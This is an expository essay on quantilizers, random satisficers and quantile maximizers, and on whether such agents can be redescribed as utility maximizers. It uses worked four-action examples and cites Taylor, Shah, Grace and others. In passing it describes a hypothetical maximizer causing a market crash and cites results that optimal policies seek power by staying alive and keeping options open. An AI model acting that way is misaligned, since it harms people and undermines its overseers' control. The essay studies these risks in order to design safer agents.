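# Quantilizers and Random Choice Among Acceptable Actions as Alternatives to Maximizing

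## The designs and the question they raise

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that chooses at random among good actions instead of taking the best one it can find. It starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, ranks those actions by how well they serve its goal, and picks one at random from the top of the ranking. A few related designs also deliberately avoid maximizing. Some choose at random among all actions that meet a fixed standard, and others mix their actions to hit a target on average. Their proposers hope that an agent that settles for a good action will be safer than one that always takes the best. The designs raise the question of whether such an agent really fails to maximize or only maximizes something other than its stated goal. This is a question in decision theory, and part of it is older than the designs.

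### Maximizing expected utility

The menu is the set of actions available in one decision. Each action leads to an outcome or, if its results are uncertain, to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A utility function over outcomes assigns each outcome one number, which doesn't depend on the menu the outcome came from or the action that produced it.

*Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, defines expected utility maximization as taking the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximizer would choose a guaranteed 6 over the toss.

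One small example illustrates all the designs. An agent can choose among four actions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, whose certain results have utilities 10, 8, 5 and 1. An expected utility maximizer always chooses *a*.

A maximizer can do harm when its utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the quantilizer, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores market crashes. If the most profitable trading strategy causes a crash, a maximizer adopts it anyway. Suppose action a, with its utility of 10, is that strategy. Its utility is correct as a measure of profit but badly wrong as a measure of what the designers want, and the maximizer takes it with probability 1.

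A search for the highest score over a large set of actions favours actions that the function scores too high, and many of these will be strategies that nobody thought of when writing the function. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. The paper adds that human preferences are hard to learn and may be hard to combine across the people affected, so a designer cannot count on writing a better function.

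### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which appears in the proceedings of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Her design needs a utility function, a base distribution γ over the available actions, and a number q greater than 0 and at most 1. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human would be to perform it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

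One can compute the probabilities by sorting the actions from highest to lowest expected utility, then going down the list and adding up the probability that γ gives each action until the sum reaches q. The expected utility at that point is the cutoff.

- An action above the cutoff gets the probability γ gave it, divided by q.
- An action below the cutoff gets probability 0.
- Actions exactly at the cutoff share whatever part of q is still unfilled, in proportion to their probabilities under γ, and each share is again divided by q.

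Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule for ties follows *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which writes the quantilizer as a single formula. Turner and Tadepalli note that their definition, unlike Taylor's, doesn't need an arbitrary ordering of tied actions.

In the four-action example, let γ be uniform, so that each action has probability 1/4, and let q be 1/2. Actions a and b together make up the top half. The agent chooses each with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so its expected utility is 9.

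The third clause applies even without a tie. At q = 3/8, action a uses up 1/4 and leaves 1/8 for b, which is half of b's share under γ. Dividing by 3/8 gives probabilities of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. If q is 1/2 again and the utility of c is raised to 8, b and c tie. Action a still has probability 1/2, while b and c get 1/4 each. An arbitrary ordering could instead have given b the whole remaining half. The expected utility would be 9 either way, but the agent would behave differently.

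At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, taking each of the four actions a quarter of the time. As q approaches 0, only the best actions are left, and the agent maximizes. With four equally likely actions, the agent always takes a at any q of 1/4 or less. However small q is, a quantilizer never takes an action to which γ gives probability 0, so it maximizes only over the actions that its base distribution contains.

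A designer can approximate a quantilizer without listing every action. For q = 0.1, the designer can draw a thousand actions from γ, estimate the expected utility of each, and pick one at random from the best hundred. Human demonstrations of a task can replace the draws, in which case the agent ranks the demonstrations and imitates one from the top fraction. The method requires many more draws when q is tiny, since an agent that samples from the top millionth needs millions of draws to find any action in that fraction.

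MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function favors good results, and γ keeps the agent near familiar ways of getting them. If a system's goal is to reduce cancer rates, a plan that does so by spreading some other fatal illness might score very well. But if hardly any human would carry out that plan, it has very little probability under γ, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. If one of 10,000 equally likely actions is a disaster with the top score, a maximizer always takes it, while a 0.1-quantilizer takes it one time in a thousand. With only four actions the protection is poor, and the q = 1/2 quantilizer still crashes the market half the time.

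*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick from a large heap is very likely sound, even though nobody has inspected any single apple, but a hard enough search for the best one might leave only bad apples to choose from. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. The definition of a quantilizer leaves this open because it takes γ as given. For any non-negative cost, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ, and no other agent that respects this bound has a higher expected utility.

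### Fixed thresholds and set targets

The idea of settling for "good enough" goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described people as choosing by aspiration levels, which are standards an option has to meet. An agent that chooses this way is called a satisficer. Satisficing separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones but doesn't specify which acceptable action to take, so even an agent that always takes the best one is a satisficer.

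A fixed-threshold random chooser fills that gap. It picks at random among the actions that score at least a fixed level t. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, every action whose expected utility is at least t is equally likely. With t = 5, the agent in the example takes a, b or c with probability 1/3 each, for an expected utility of about 7.67. If t were 11, no action would qualify and the formula would give every action probability 0, so a working system would need another rule for that case.

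*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* studies aspiration policies, which randomize so that the expected total of some evaluation, such as utility over a whole task, meets a target or falls within a target range. Many mixtures can do this, and the agent chooses among them using additional performance and safety criteria.

The table shows how each rule chooses among the four actions. The aspiration policy's target is 7, and the mixture shown is one of many that reach it.

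| Rule | a (10) | b (8) | c (5) | d (1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7.67 |
| Random chooser, t = 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7.67 |
| Aspiration policy, target 7 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 (base distribution) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 6 |

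The quantilizer with q = 3/4 and the random chooser with t = 5 behave identically here, but they follow different rules. A quantilizer judges an action relative to the other actions and to γ, while the random chooser compares the action's utility with a fixed threshold. If the utility of c fell from 5 to 4, the random chooser would drop c because 4 is below the threshold. The quantilizer would still take c a third of the time, because c would still rank third of four.

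The literature does not separate the names this clearly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses "quantilising agent" for a design whose threshold δ is a parameter fixed in advance, so the design is closer to the random chooser than to Taylor's quantilizer.

### Maximizing a quantile

Quantilizers are easily confused with quantile maximizers, which come from economics. A quantile of a distribution is the value below which a given share of it lies, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed a model of an agent who ranks lotteries by a fixed quantile of their utility instead of by the mean, as an expected utility maximizer would. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, worked out which preferences characterize such an agent. In her notation, a τ-quantile maximizer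 chooses the act with the highest τ-quantile of utility. At τ = 0 the agent compares acts only by their worst possible result, and at τ = 1 only by their best.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 5 and a gamble with a 49 percent chance of utility 10 and a 51 percent chance of utility 1. The gamble's expected utility is 5.41, so an expected utility maximizer accepts it. Its median is 1, so a median maximizer takes the sure 5. Its 0.75-quantile is 10, so an agent that maximizes that quantile accepts the gamble. Manski showed that agents who maximize higher quantiles are more willing to take risks, and that any change to the utilities that preserves their order leaves a quantile maximizer's choices the same.

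All of these agents maximize, because they take the lottery with the highest number, but they compute a different number for each lottery than an expected utility maximizer does. Their quantile describes the spread of results that one action might have, while the fraction q in a quantilizer describes a spread of actions, and the agent draws at random from part of it. In the four-action example, each action's result is certain, so every quantile of its utility is just that utility. A median maximizer therefore takes action a every time, while the quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes a and b equally often. Readers will probably keep meeting both terms, since work on the economic theory continues. For example, *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (2025) extends methods for applying the theory to decisions over time.

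### Maximizers in other words?

A satisficer can be described as a maximizer of a different utility function, even though the two look like opposites. For example, a satisficer with threshold 5 accepts outcomes a, b and c, which have utilities 10, 8 and 5, and rejects d, which has utility 1. A new function can replace these utilities with 1 for every outcome at or above the threshold and 0 for every outcome below it. Outcomes a, b and c then tie for the maximum, so the satisficer maximizes the new function whichever of them it takes.

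Economists have long known a version of this idea. Manski discusses an agent who maximizes the probability of an outcome above some critical value, a model he traces at least to Harald Cramér in 1930. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that such an agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer whose utility function takes only the values 1 and 0.

An agent that randomizes can still be redescribed as maximizing a different utility function. A maximizer with a single best action has no reason to randomize, and an agent that rates a above b but takes b half the time is not maximizing its original utilities. The redescription, however, replaces those utilities. Under the new function, the random chooser's three options are equally good, so choosing among them at random loses nothing. For the quantilizer with q = 1/2, a similar function assigns 1 to the outcomes of a and b and 0 to those of c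 and d. Neither function explains why the actions are chosen equally often rather than, say, a being chosen nine times in ten, and nothing so far ensures that a function made to fit one menu will fit the next.

The question matters in practice because many theoretical arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern maximizers. One of them, which Turner and co-authors published in 2021, holds that for most reward functions in fully observable environments, some optimal policy seeks power by staying alive or keeping its options open. If a quantilizer can be redescribed as a maximizer, a critic may try to apply that result to it. The critic would still have to show that the argument covers the redescribed goal, since a result about most reward functions can fail for one that is flat above a threshold. Proving that quantilizers are not maximizers would not exempt them from every such argument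 either, because Turner and Tadepalli extended the power-seeking result to satisficers that choose at random and to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, without assuming that either maximizes anything.

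## What counts as redescribing an agent as a maximizer

Whether a utility function fits an agent depends on how much of the agent's behavior the function has to account for. It is easy to find a function that allows everything the agent does, harder to find one that also rules out what the agent never does, and harder still to find one that works for every decision the agent could face. Four standards separate these demands, from loosest to strictest. In all of them, an action the agent "might take" is one it takes with probability above zero.

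- Weak fit: every action the agent might take maximizes the proposed utility function.
- Exact fit on one menu: the actions the agent might take are exactly the maximizers on that menu, so the function must also score every other action lower.
- Exact fit across menus: one and the same utility function gives an exact fit on every menu.
- Fit of the probabilities: the proposed objective also explains how often the agent takes each action.

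### The standards applied to four actions

The quantilizer with q = 1/2 and a uniform base distribution takes b half the time, although a scores higher, so the stated utilities of 10, 8, 5 and 1 don't give it even a weak fit. But a weak fit requires only that some utility function work, and one that assigns 3 to every outcome does. All four actions then tie for the maximum, so any action the agent takes maximizes utility. The same reasoning applies to any agent, so a constant function also gives a weak fit to a chess program, a falling rock and an agent that always takes d.

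Requiring an exact fit on one menu rules out the constant function here, because c and d would maximize it too. The function that gives 1 to the outcomes of a and b and 0 to the rest does fit exactly. The same method works for any agent, however strange, as long as each action leads with certainty to its own distinct outcome. For example, if an agent only ever takes c, the function that gives 1 to c's outcome and 0 to the rest fits it exactly.

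The redescription can fail when two actions share an outcome and the agent takes only one of them, or when results are uncertain. Suppose the agent can choose a, d or a fair coin toss between their outcomes, which has an expected utility of 5.5. The base distribution gives probability 1/2 to the toss, 1/2 to d and none to a, perhaps because no human would take a directly. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 then always takes the toss. For an exact fit, the toss would need a higher expected value than both a and d, which is impossible because its expected value is the average of theirs.

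To pass exact fit across menus, a critic must use the same function for every decision. The random chooser with threshold 5 still passes when results are certain. A function that gives 0 to the outcome of d and 1 to every other outcome fits its choices on the full menu, on the menu of a and d, where it takes a, and on the menu of b and c, where it might take either.

The quantilizer fails because no single utility function fits it exactly on every menu. An exact fit on the full menu requires a and b to have equal utility. If c and d drop off the menu and the base distribution is uniform over what remains, the top half consists of a alone, so an exact fit requires a to have more utility than b. Testing for weak fit would not reveal this conflict, because the random chooser's function gives a weak fit to this quantilizer on every menu made from the four actions.

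Requiring a utility function to explain the agent's choice probabilities is a stricter test still. On the full menu, the same 0/1 function exactly fits both the quantilizer with q = 3/8, which takes a twice as often as b, and the one with q = 1/2, which takes them equally often. No utility function over outcomes could explain the difference, because every way of dividing the choices among tied actions has the same expected utility. A random utility model, which treats the agent as drawing a utility function from a fixed distribution and then maximizing it, might explain the difference. So might an objective that scores the whole distribution of actions.

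For each agent, the table lists a function that passes, written as the values of a, b, c and d. This assumes that results are certain and, for the random chooser, that every menu has at least one acceptable action.

| Agent | Weak fit | Exact fit on the full menu | Exact fit across menus | Fit of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10, 8, 5, 1 | 10, 8, 5, 1 | 10, 8, 5, 1 |
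| Random chooser, t = 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | none |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | none | none |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | none |

In the last row, a constant function passes even the test across menus. The agent might take any option on any menu, so it is accurate to describe it as indifferent among outcomes, but this leaves out the base distribution the agent imitates.

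### Outcomes, acts and histories

All of these functions assign numbers to outcomes, but a critic who wants to call the quantilizer a maximizer can assign numbers to something else.

If a utility function assigns values to acts, two acts with the same result can have different values. A broker might make the same profit from an honest trade or from an inside tip, and the function can rank the honest trade higher. It can also give the coin toss in the earlier example a separate value. But it can't describe the quantilizer as a maximizer across menus, because a and b are the same acts on the large menu and the small one. The critic would have to value each act together with the menu it came from, so that taking b from four options is worth 1 and taking b from two is worth 0.

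We can redescribe an agent as maximizing a utility function over histories, which are complete records of what happened, including the menus the agent faced and the acts it chose. There are good reasons to care about histories. For example, whether someone kept a promise depends on what they said earlier as well as on how things stand now.

The choice between outcomes and histories matters for coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will end up worse off by its own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay presenting such arguments, repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. If the outcomes are cities, no utility function fits these preferences, because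 each city in the cycle would need a higher number than the one before it. If the outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can fit the traveler's choices, since the traveler may simply enjoy the ride. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the passenger, who may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

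### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that every agent maximizes some utility function. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action after each possible history. Shah's function U(h, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent's total utility is the sum of U over all its decisions.

Suppose an agent faces the four-action menu twice, and its policy is to take a first and b second. Following the policy earns 1 each time, for a total of 2. Taking a twice earns 1, and taking d and then c earns nothing. Only following the policy earns 2, so the function fits it exactly. A function built the same way would fit a policy of taking d and then c. Because the history includes the menu, such a function can also fit an agent whose ranking of a and b changes from one menu to the next.

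The construction can fail if an action can end the process early. An agent whose policy leads to an early shutdown might do better by breaking its policy once, staying in operation, and then getting a 1 at every later step. Giving the agent 0 at every step after it departs from its policy fixes this.

Grace illustrates the result with a creature that twitches on the ground. Some utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches in exactly those circumstances, so the creature maximizes it perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the general point that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Shah concluded that an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense.

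He was responding to the argument that advanced AI must be dangerous because rational agents maximize expected utility. His reasoning also weakens the claim that a quantilizer is "just a maximizer". If that claim rests on a function over histories, it is equally true of the twitching creature, so it can't show that the quantilizer has the dangers people associate with maximizers.

Shah's function assumes a policy that picks one action after each history. The natural extension to a random policy gives 1 to every action that the policy might take and 0 to the rest. For the random chooser with threshold 5, actions a, b and c each get 1. The random chooser earns 1 at every step, but so does an agent that always takes c, and so does one that takes action a 98 percent of the time, because the function depends only on which actions are possible, not on how often the policy takes them. If the policy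 gives every action a nonzero probability, the function is 1 everywhere, which makes it the constant function again. This happens for a quantilizer with q = 1 and a base distribution that covers the whole menu.

Giving each action a value equal to its probability does not explain why the quantilizer with q = 3/8 randomizes. Under this value function, a is worth 2/3 and b is worth 1/3, so the quantilizer gets (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 per decision on average. An agent that always takes a gets 2/3, so randomizing is a mistake.

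A function over long histories could instead reward those in which a makes up two thirds of the choices. But an agent that repeats a, a, b forever meets that standard perfectly without any randomness, while the quantilizer will miss it by a little in most runs. So the quantilizer's random policy isn't the best one under this function, even though the function rewards histories like those the quantilizer typically produces.

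### What the construction leaves open

Shah objected to inferring that an agent cares about anything merely because it is intelligent, but he didn't claim that AI systems will lack goals. In a comment on Grace's essay, he accepted that the argument from coherence to maximizing works if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simple. Coherence arguments can therefore support expected utility as the right model for an agent that is already pursuing goals, but they can't show that a given agent has goals.

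Grace's main reply is that the construction is based only on behavior. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so finding a function that fits its behavior doesn't settle the question. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the car. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably resolve their argument and drive off.

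In Grace's AI example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for evenings only. An observer can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases first. But if the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it still has a reason to change. Grace adds that coherence arguments can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible, so the fact that every behavior is possible doesn't show that the arguments have no effect.

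Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that nobody has a satisfactory account of what these internal preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behavior, which leaves the definition open to Shah's objection. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in games. One could prove theorems about health points, which are somewhat related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

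Ngo's objection is strong for AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but weaker for a quantilizer built to Taylor's specification, because its designers wrote the parts. The agent ranks actions by their stated utilities, and the 0/1 function plays no role in the ranking. An observer can write that function down only after finding out which actions the agent takes. By Grace's standard, then, the 0/1 function is a poor account of what a quantilizer prefers, even on the one menu where it fits exactly.

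Training could narrow down what an agent's utility depends on. Developers who use reinforcement learning adjust a system to do more of whatever earns a high score. If the score depends on results, a system that goes around in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove preferences for circular histories or particular patterns of twitching. We could then reasonably expect a trained system to have preferences about outcomes, and Shah's function would describe almost none of the systems developers produce.

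This argument is plausible, but it relies on a premise about how developers train AI systems, and Shah's point was that coherence alone doesn't supply such a premise. Training would also leave some preferences over histories in place, because it can only act on differences that affect the score. How far the argument applies to a quantilizer depends on what developers train. If they train only the part that estimates utilities and leave the sampling rule fixed, the agent keeps sampling however well it scores. If they also let training change the sampling rule, and score the agent by its stated utility, then always taking action a scores 10 while the quantilizer with q = 1/2 scores 9, so training will push the agent toward maximizing.

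### The objection from a single run

An observer can see an agent's actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. Suppose the quantilizer with q = 1/2 makes four decisions and takes b, a, a and b. Those choices maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other, which seems to leave no frequencies to explain.

The way computers produce random numbers strengthens the objection. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a series of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out every choice in advance. A quantilizer that runs on such a generator has a deterministic policy, so Shah's original function fits it without being extended to random policies.

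But a redescription is supposed to cover what the agent would do in other cases as well as what it did in one. The function written for b, a, a, b doesn't predict a fifth decision, or what the agent would have done if c and d had been missing. Another run of the same design might produce a, a, b, a, and the critic would need a new function for it.

The same answer works for the seed. Suppose the quantilizer takes a when the seed is 17 and b when it is 18, with the same menu and the same outcomes both times. A single utility function over outcomes has to cover both cases, so it must give a and b equal utility, just as it would if the choice were truly random. The critic can avoid this only by including the seed in the history and rewarding a after 17 and b after 18, which again copies the policy into the utility function. The designers care about what happens across seeds. They calculate that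 a 0.1-quantilizer will take a disastrous action one time in a thousand before anyone knows which numbers the generator will produce.

The objection does succeed against one kind of faulty design. If a programmer restarts the generator from the same seed before every decision, the agent makes the same draw each time, so it always takes the same action from the four-action menu, perhaps b. That agent is deterministic, and a critic should test it as one instead of as a quantilizer.

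### Which standard makes the question substantive

Requiring the numbers to attach to outcomes excludes Shah's function. Considering other cases is not enough, because a policy already covers every possible history. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows the effect of this requirement in a world where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so the constant function again fits every policy.

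Some policies in such a world fit only a constant utility function over states. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If it stays in state X when it could move to Y, X must be at least as valuable as Y, and if it also stays in Y when it could move to X, the two must be equally valuable. This holds for every pair, so all states must have equal value. Requiring an exact fit across menus rules out the constant function too, because it makes moving as good as staying, yet the agent never moves. A utility function over histories could still fit the policy by assigning more value to histories in which the agent stays put.

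Fit of the probabilities would be too strict a test of whether an agent maximizes. An ordinary expected utility maximizer might toss a coin to choose between two equally good actions, and it would fail this test because its utility function doesn't explain why it used a fair coin instead of a weighted one. Weak fit is too lenient, because every agent passes it. Exact fit on one menu excludes very little when results are certain.

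The question has a real answer when the standard requires a single utility function over outcomes to fit the agent's choices exactly across menus. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it chooses. The critic also has to decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the agent's choices. If "b, taken from four options" and "b, taken from two" may count as different outcomes whenever the agent treats them differently, the function is in effect defined over histories, and every agent passes again.

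## Choosing at random among acceptable actions

A designer who wants an agent to settle for "good enough" has to decide what that standard applies to. Suppose a trading program should make a profit of at least 5. It could look for outcomes worth at least 5, for single trades whose expected profit is at least 5, or for whole trading plans whose expected total profit is at least 5. These standards are equivalent if the program makes a single decision and knows how each trade will turn out, but they differ once results are uncertain. An agent that chooses at random among acceptable outcomes is maximizing the same utility function whatever options it has, while an agent that chooses at random among actions with acceptable expected utility is not.

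### Thresholds on outcomes

Suppose that when nothing on the menu is acceptable, the random chooser takes the best option available, choosing at random if several tie. When every option's outcome is certain, this agent maximizes min(U, t), the lower of the outcome's utility U and the threshold t. This function lowers every utility above t to t and leaves the rest unchanged. With t = 5, the utilities of a, b, c and d go from 10, 8, 5 and 1 to 5, 5, 5 and 1.

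On every menu, the options the agent might take are exactly those that maximize min(U, t). If at least one option is acceptable, the highest value of min(U, t) is t, and only the acceptable options reach it. If none is acceptable, min(U, t) equals U for every option, so the maximizers are the options with the highest U.

The 0/1 step function matches the agent's choices only when the menu contains an acceptable option. If we add a fifth option e with utility 3 and offer the agent only d and e, it takes e. The step function assigns 0 to both, so an agent maximizing it could just as well take d.

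With a different fallback rule, a different function fits the agent's choices. If the agent picks at random when nothing is acceptable, the step function fits exactly, but min(U, t) does not. Suppose the agent instead takes a default action, such as doing nothing, that is on every menu and falls below the threshold. Then a function that gives 2 to acceptable outcomes, 1 to the default and 0 to everything else fits exactly.

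However, the fit depends on the threshold staying fixed. An agent that accepts any action scoring at least the average of its menu has the same conflict as the quantilizer. It might take a or b from the full menu, where the average is 6, but it takes only a from a menu of a and b, where the average is 9.

So the critic is right that the random chooser is a maximizer when the threshold is fixed and results are certain. We can infer little about its safety from this, because an agent that always takes a and crashes the market also maximizes min(U, 5). Any protection the random chooser offers comes from how it picks among options with equal capped utility.

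### Luce's rule and random utility

The capped function doesn't explain why the agent takes a, b and c equally often, but a random utility model can, because in that model the agent draws a new utility function before each decision.

The model of the random chooser starts with the capped utilities, which are 5 for a, b and c, 3 for e, and 1 for d, and adds to each an independent random number between −0.5 and 0.5. These additions are too small to reorder options with different capped utilities, but they put a, b and c in a random order. On the full menu, a, b and c each rank first a third of the time. On a menu of a, b and d, a and b each rank first half the time. The model matches the random chooser's frequencies on every menu.

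This construction is a case of a general result about a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s. Luce's rule gives each option a fixed positive weight, and the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The odds between two options therefore never depend on what else is available. Luce required every option to have some chance of being chosen, so his rule can't describe an agent that never takes d when a is available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, dropped that requirement and kept Luce's main axiom. They proved that an agent satisfies the axiom exactly when it finds the best options according to one fixed ranking and then applies Luce's rule to those tied for best. They also showed that such agents fit a random utility model, at least when the possible outcomes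 can be listed.

The random chooser is an agent of this kind whose ranking is min(U, t) and whose weights are equal. A designer who wants the agent to favor acceptable actions that humans often take could instead use unequal weights, such as 1, 6, 2 and 1 for a, b, c and d. On the full menu, the agent then takes a, b and c with probabilities 1/9, 2/3 and 2/9. If only a and c are available, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, so c is still twice as likely as a.

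Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also connect the rule to noisy maximizing. In a standard model of noisy choice, an option with utility u and weight w is chosen with probability proportional to w·exp(u/λ), where λ is the amount of noise. With equal weights and the capped utilities of the original four actions, the agent takes d about 0.6 percent of the time at λ = 1 and about 0.01 percent of the time at λ = 1/2. As λ approaches 0, the probability of d also approaches 0 and the other three actions remain equally likely, so the noisy maximizer of capped utility becomes the random chooser.

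Randomizing therefore does not help this agent avoid the critic's objection. A random utility model still accounts for everything the agent does, including how often it takes each action. The model is a poor description of how the agent works, though, because the agent compares utilities with a threshold and never draws a new utility function.

### Satisficing by random search

Simon's satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, or the best of them if none is. If it searches in a random order, its choice is random too. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) studies whether an observer could recognize this procedure knowing only how often an agent takes each option. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2016.

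In their illustration, a traveler looks along the shelves of an airport bookshop for something to read on the flight. The traveler's tastes are fixed, but the shop may put thrillers at the front one week and romantic comedies the next. In a numerical example with three options, two are good enough, and the traveler takes whichever of these the search reaches first. The search reaches one of them first with probability 3/8, so the traveler takes that one 3/8 of the time, the other 5/8 of the time, and never the third option.

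If the search order can follow any pattern on each menu, satisficing is consistent with every possible set of choice frequencies. An observer can explain any frequencies by assuming that all the options are good enough and that the agent looks at each option first as often as it chooses that option. In that case, saying that an agent satisfices rules out no behavior, just as saying that it maximizes some function over histories rules out none.

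The theory rules out more behavior if every option has some chance of being looked at first on every menu. Aguiar and colleagues also assume that no two options have exactly the same utility. Under these assumptions, the agent can choose randomly only among options that it sometimes takes from every menu containing them, and its other choices must follow a fixed ranking. An agent could also satisfy these restrictions if it examined the whole menu, was indifferent only among its top options, and broke ties at random. Choice frequencies therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, however long the record.

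How satisficing compares with random utility depends on whether the distribution of search orders changes from menu to menu. If the distribution is the same for every menu, and every option can come first, the satisficer's choice frequencies always fit a random utility model. Some random utility models produce frequencies that this satisficer cannot, because they let an agent choose an option sometimes but not always from one menu and never from another. Without the condition that every option can come first, satisficing with a fixed distribution allows exactly the same frequencies as random utility.

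If the search changes with the menu, the agent can violate regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because a utility function that ranks *a* highest on a menu still ranks it highest when other options are removed. Suppose our agent chooses between *a* and *b* and looks at *a* first 20% of the time. Adding *c* might move *a* to the front of the display, so that the agent looks at *a* first 50% of the time. The probability of choosing *a* then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and no random utility model fits. Yet the agent still takes only acceptable options, and min(U, 5) fits its choices exactly on both menus.

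Regularity is necessary for a random utility model but not sufficient. In an example from Aguiar and colleagues, an agent chooses a from a menu of a and b with probability 0.2. The probability falls to 0.19 when either c or d is added and to 0.17 when both are. It never rises as options are added, which is consistent with regularity. In a random utility model, however, the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks a above b but below both c and d would be 0.2 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17. This equals −0.01, and a probability can't be negative, so no random utility model can produce these choices.

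Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, found that random search with a threshold that depends on the menu is more general than random utility. It can produce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose a similar but better one. A designer who wants a random chooser to stay within the theory of maximizing therefore has to keep the threshold constant across menus, and must also keep the sampling weights constant if the choice frequencies are to fit the theory.

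### Thresholds on expected utility

Most actions have uncertain results, and Turner and Tadepalli define the random chooser so that its threshold applies to expected utility. If the threshold is 5, the available actions might be a sure 0, a sure 5, a sure 10, and a fair coin flip between 0 and 10. The coin flip is acceptable because its expected utility is 5, and only the sure 0 falls below the threshold.

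Suppose a utility function v over outcomes fits these choices exactly. The three acceptable actions must then have the same expected value, which gives

v(5) = v(10) = ½v(0) + ½v(10).

The second equality holds only if v(0) = v(10), so all three outcomes have the same utility. But then the sure 0 also maximizes v, and the agent never takes it. So no utility function over outcomes fits the agent's behavior exactly, even on this one menu.

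The proof doesn't need the sure 5. The same conflict arises whenever a menu contains an unacceptable outcome, an acceptable one, and a gamble between the two that passes the threshold. If the gamble doesn't pass the threshold, a function may still fit. For example, replacing the coin flip with a 40 percent chance of 10 lowers the gamble's expected utility to 4, and a function that gives 0 to the outcome 0 and 1 to the other two outcomes then fits exactly.

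The difference from the previous case lies in whether the agent caps utility before or after averaging.

| Action | Expected utility | Acceptable? | Cap, then average | Average, then cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Sure 5 | 5 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Sure 10 | 10 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 10 | 5 | yes | 2.5 | 5 |

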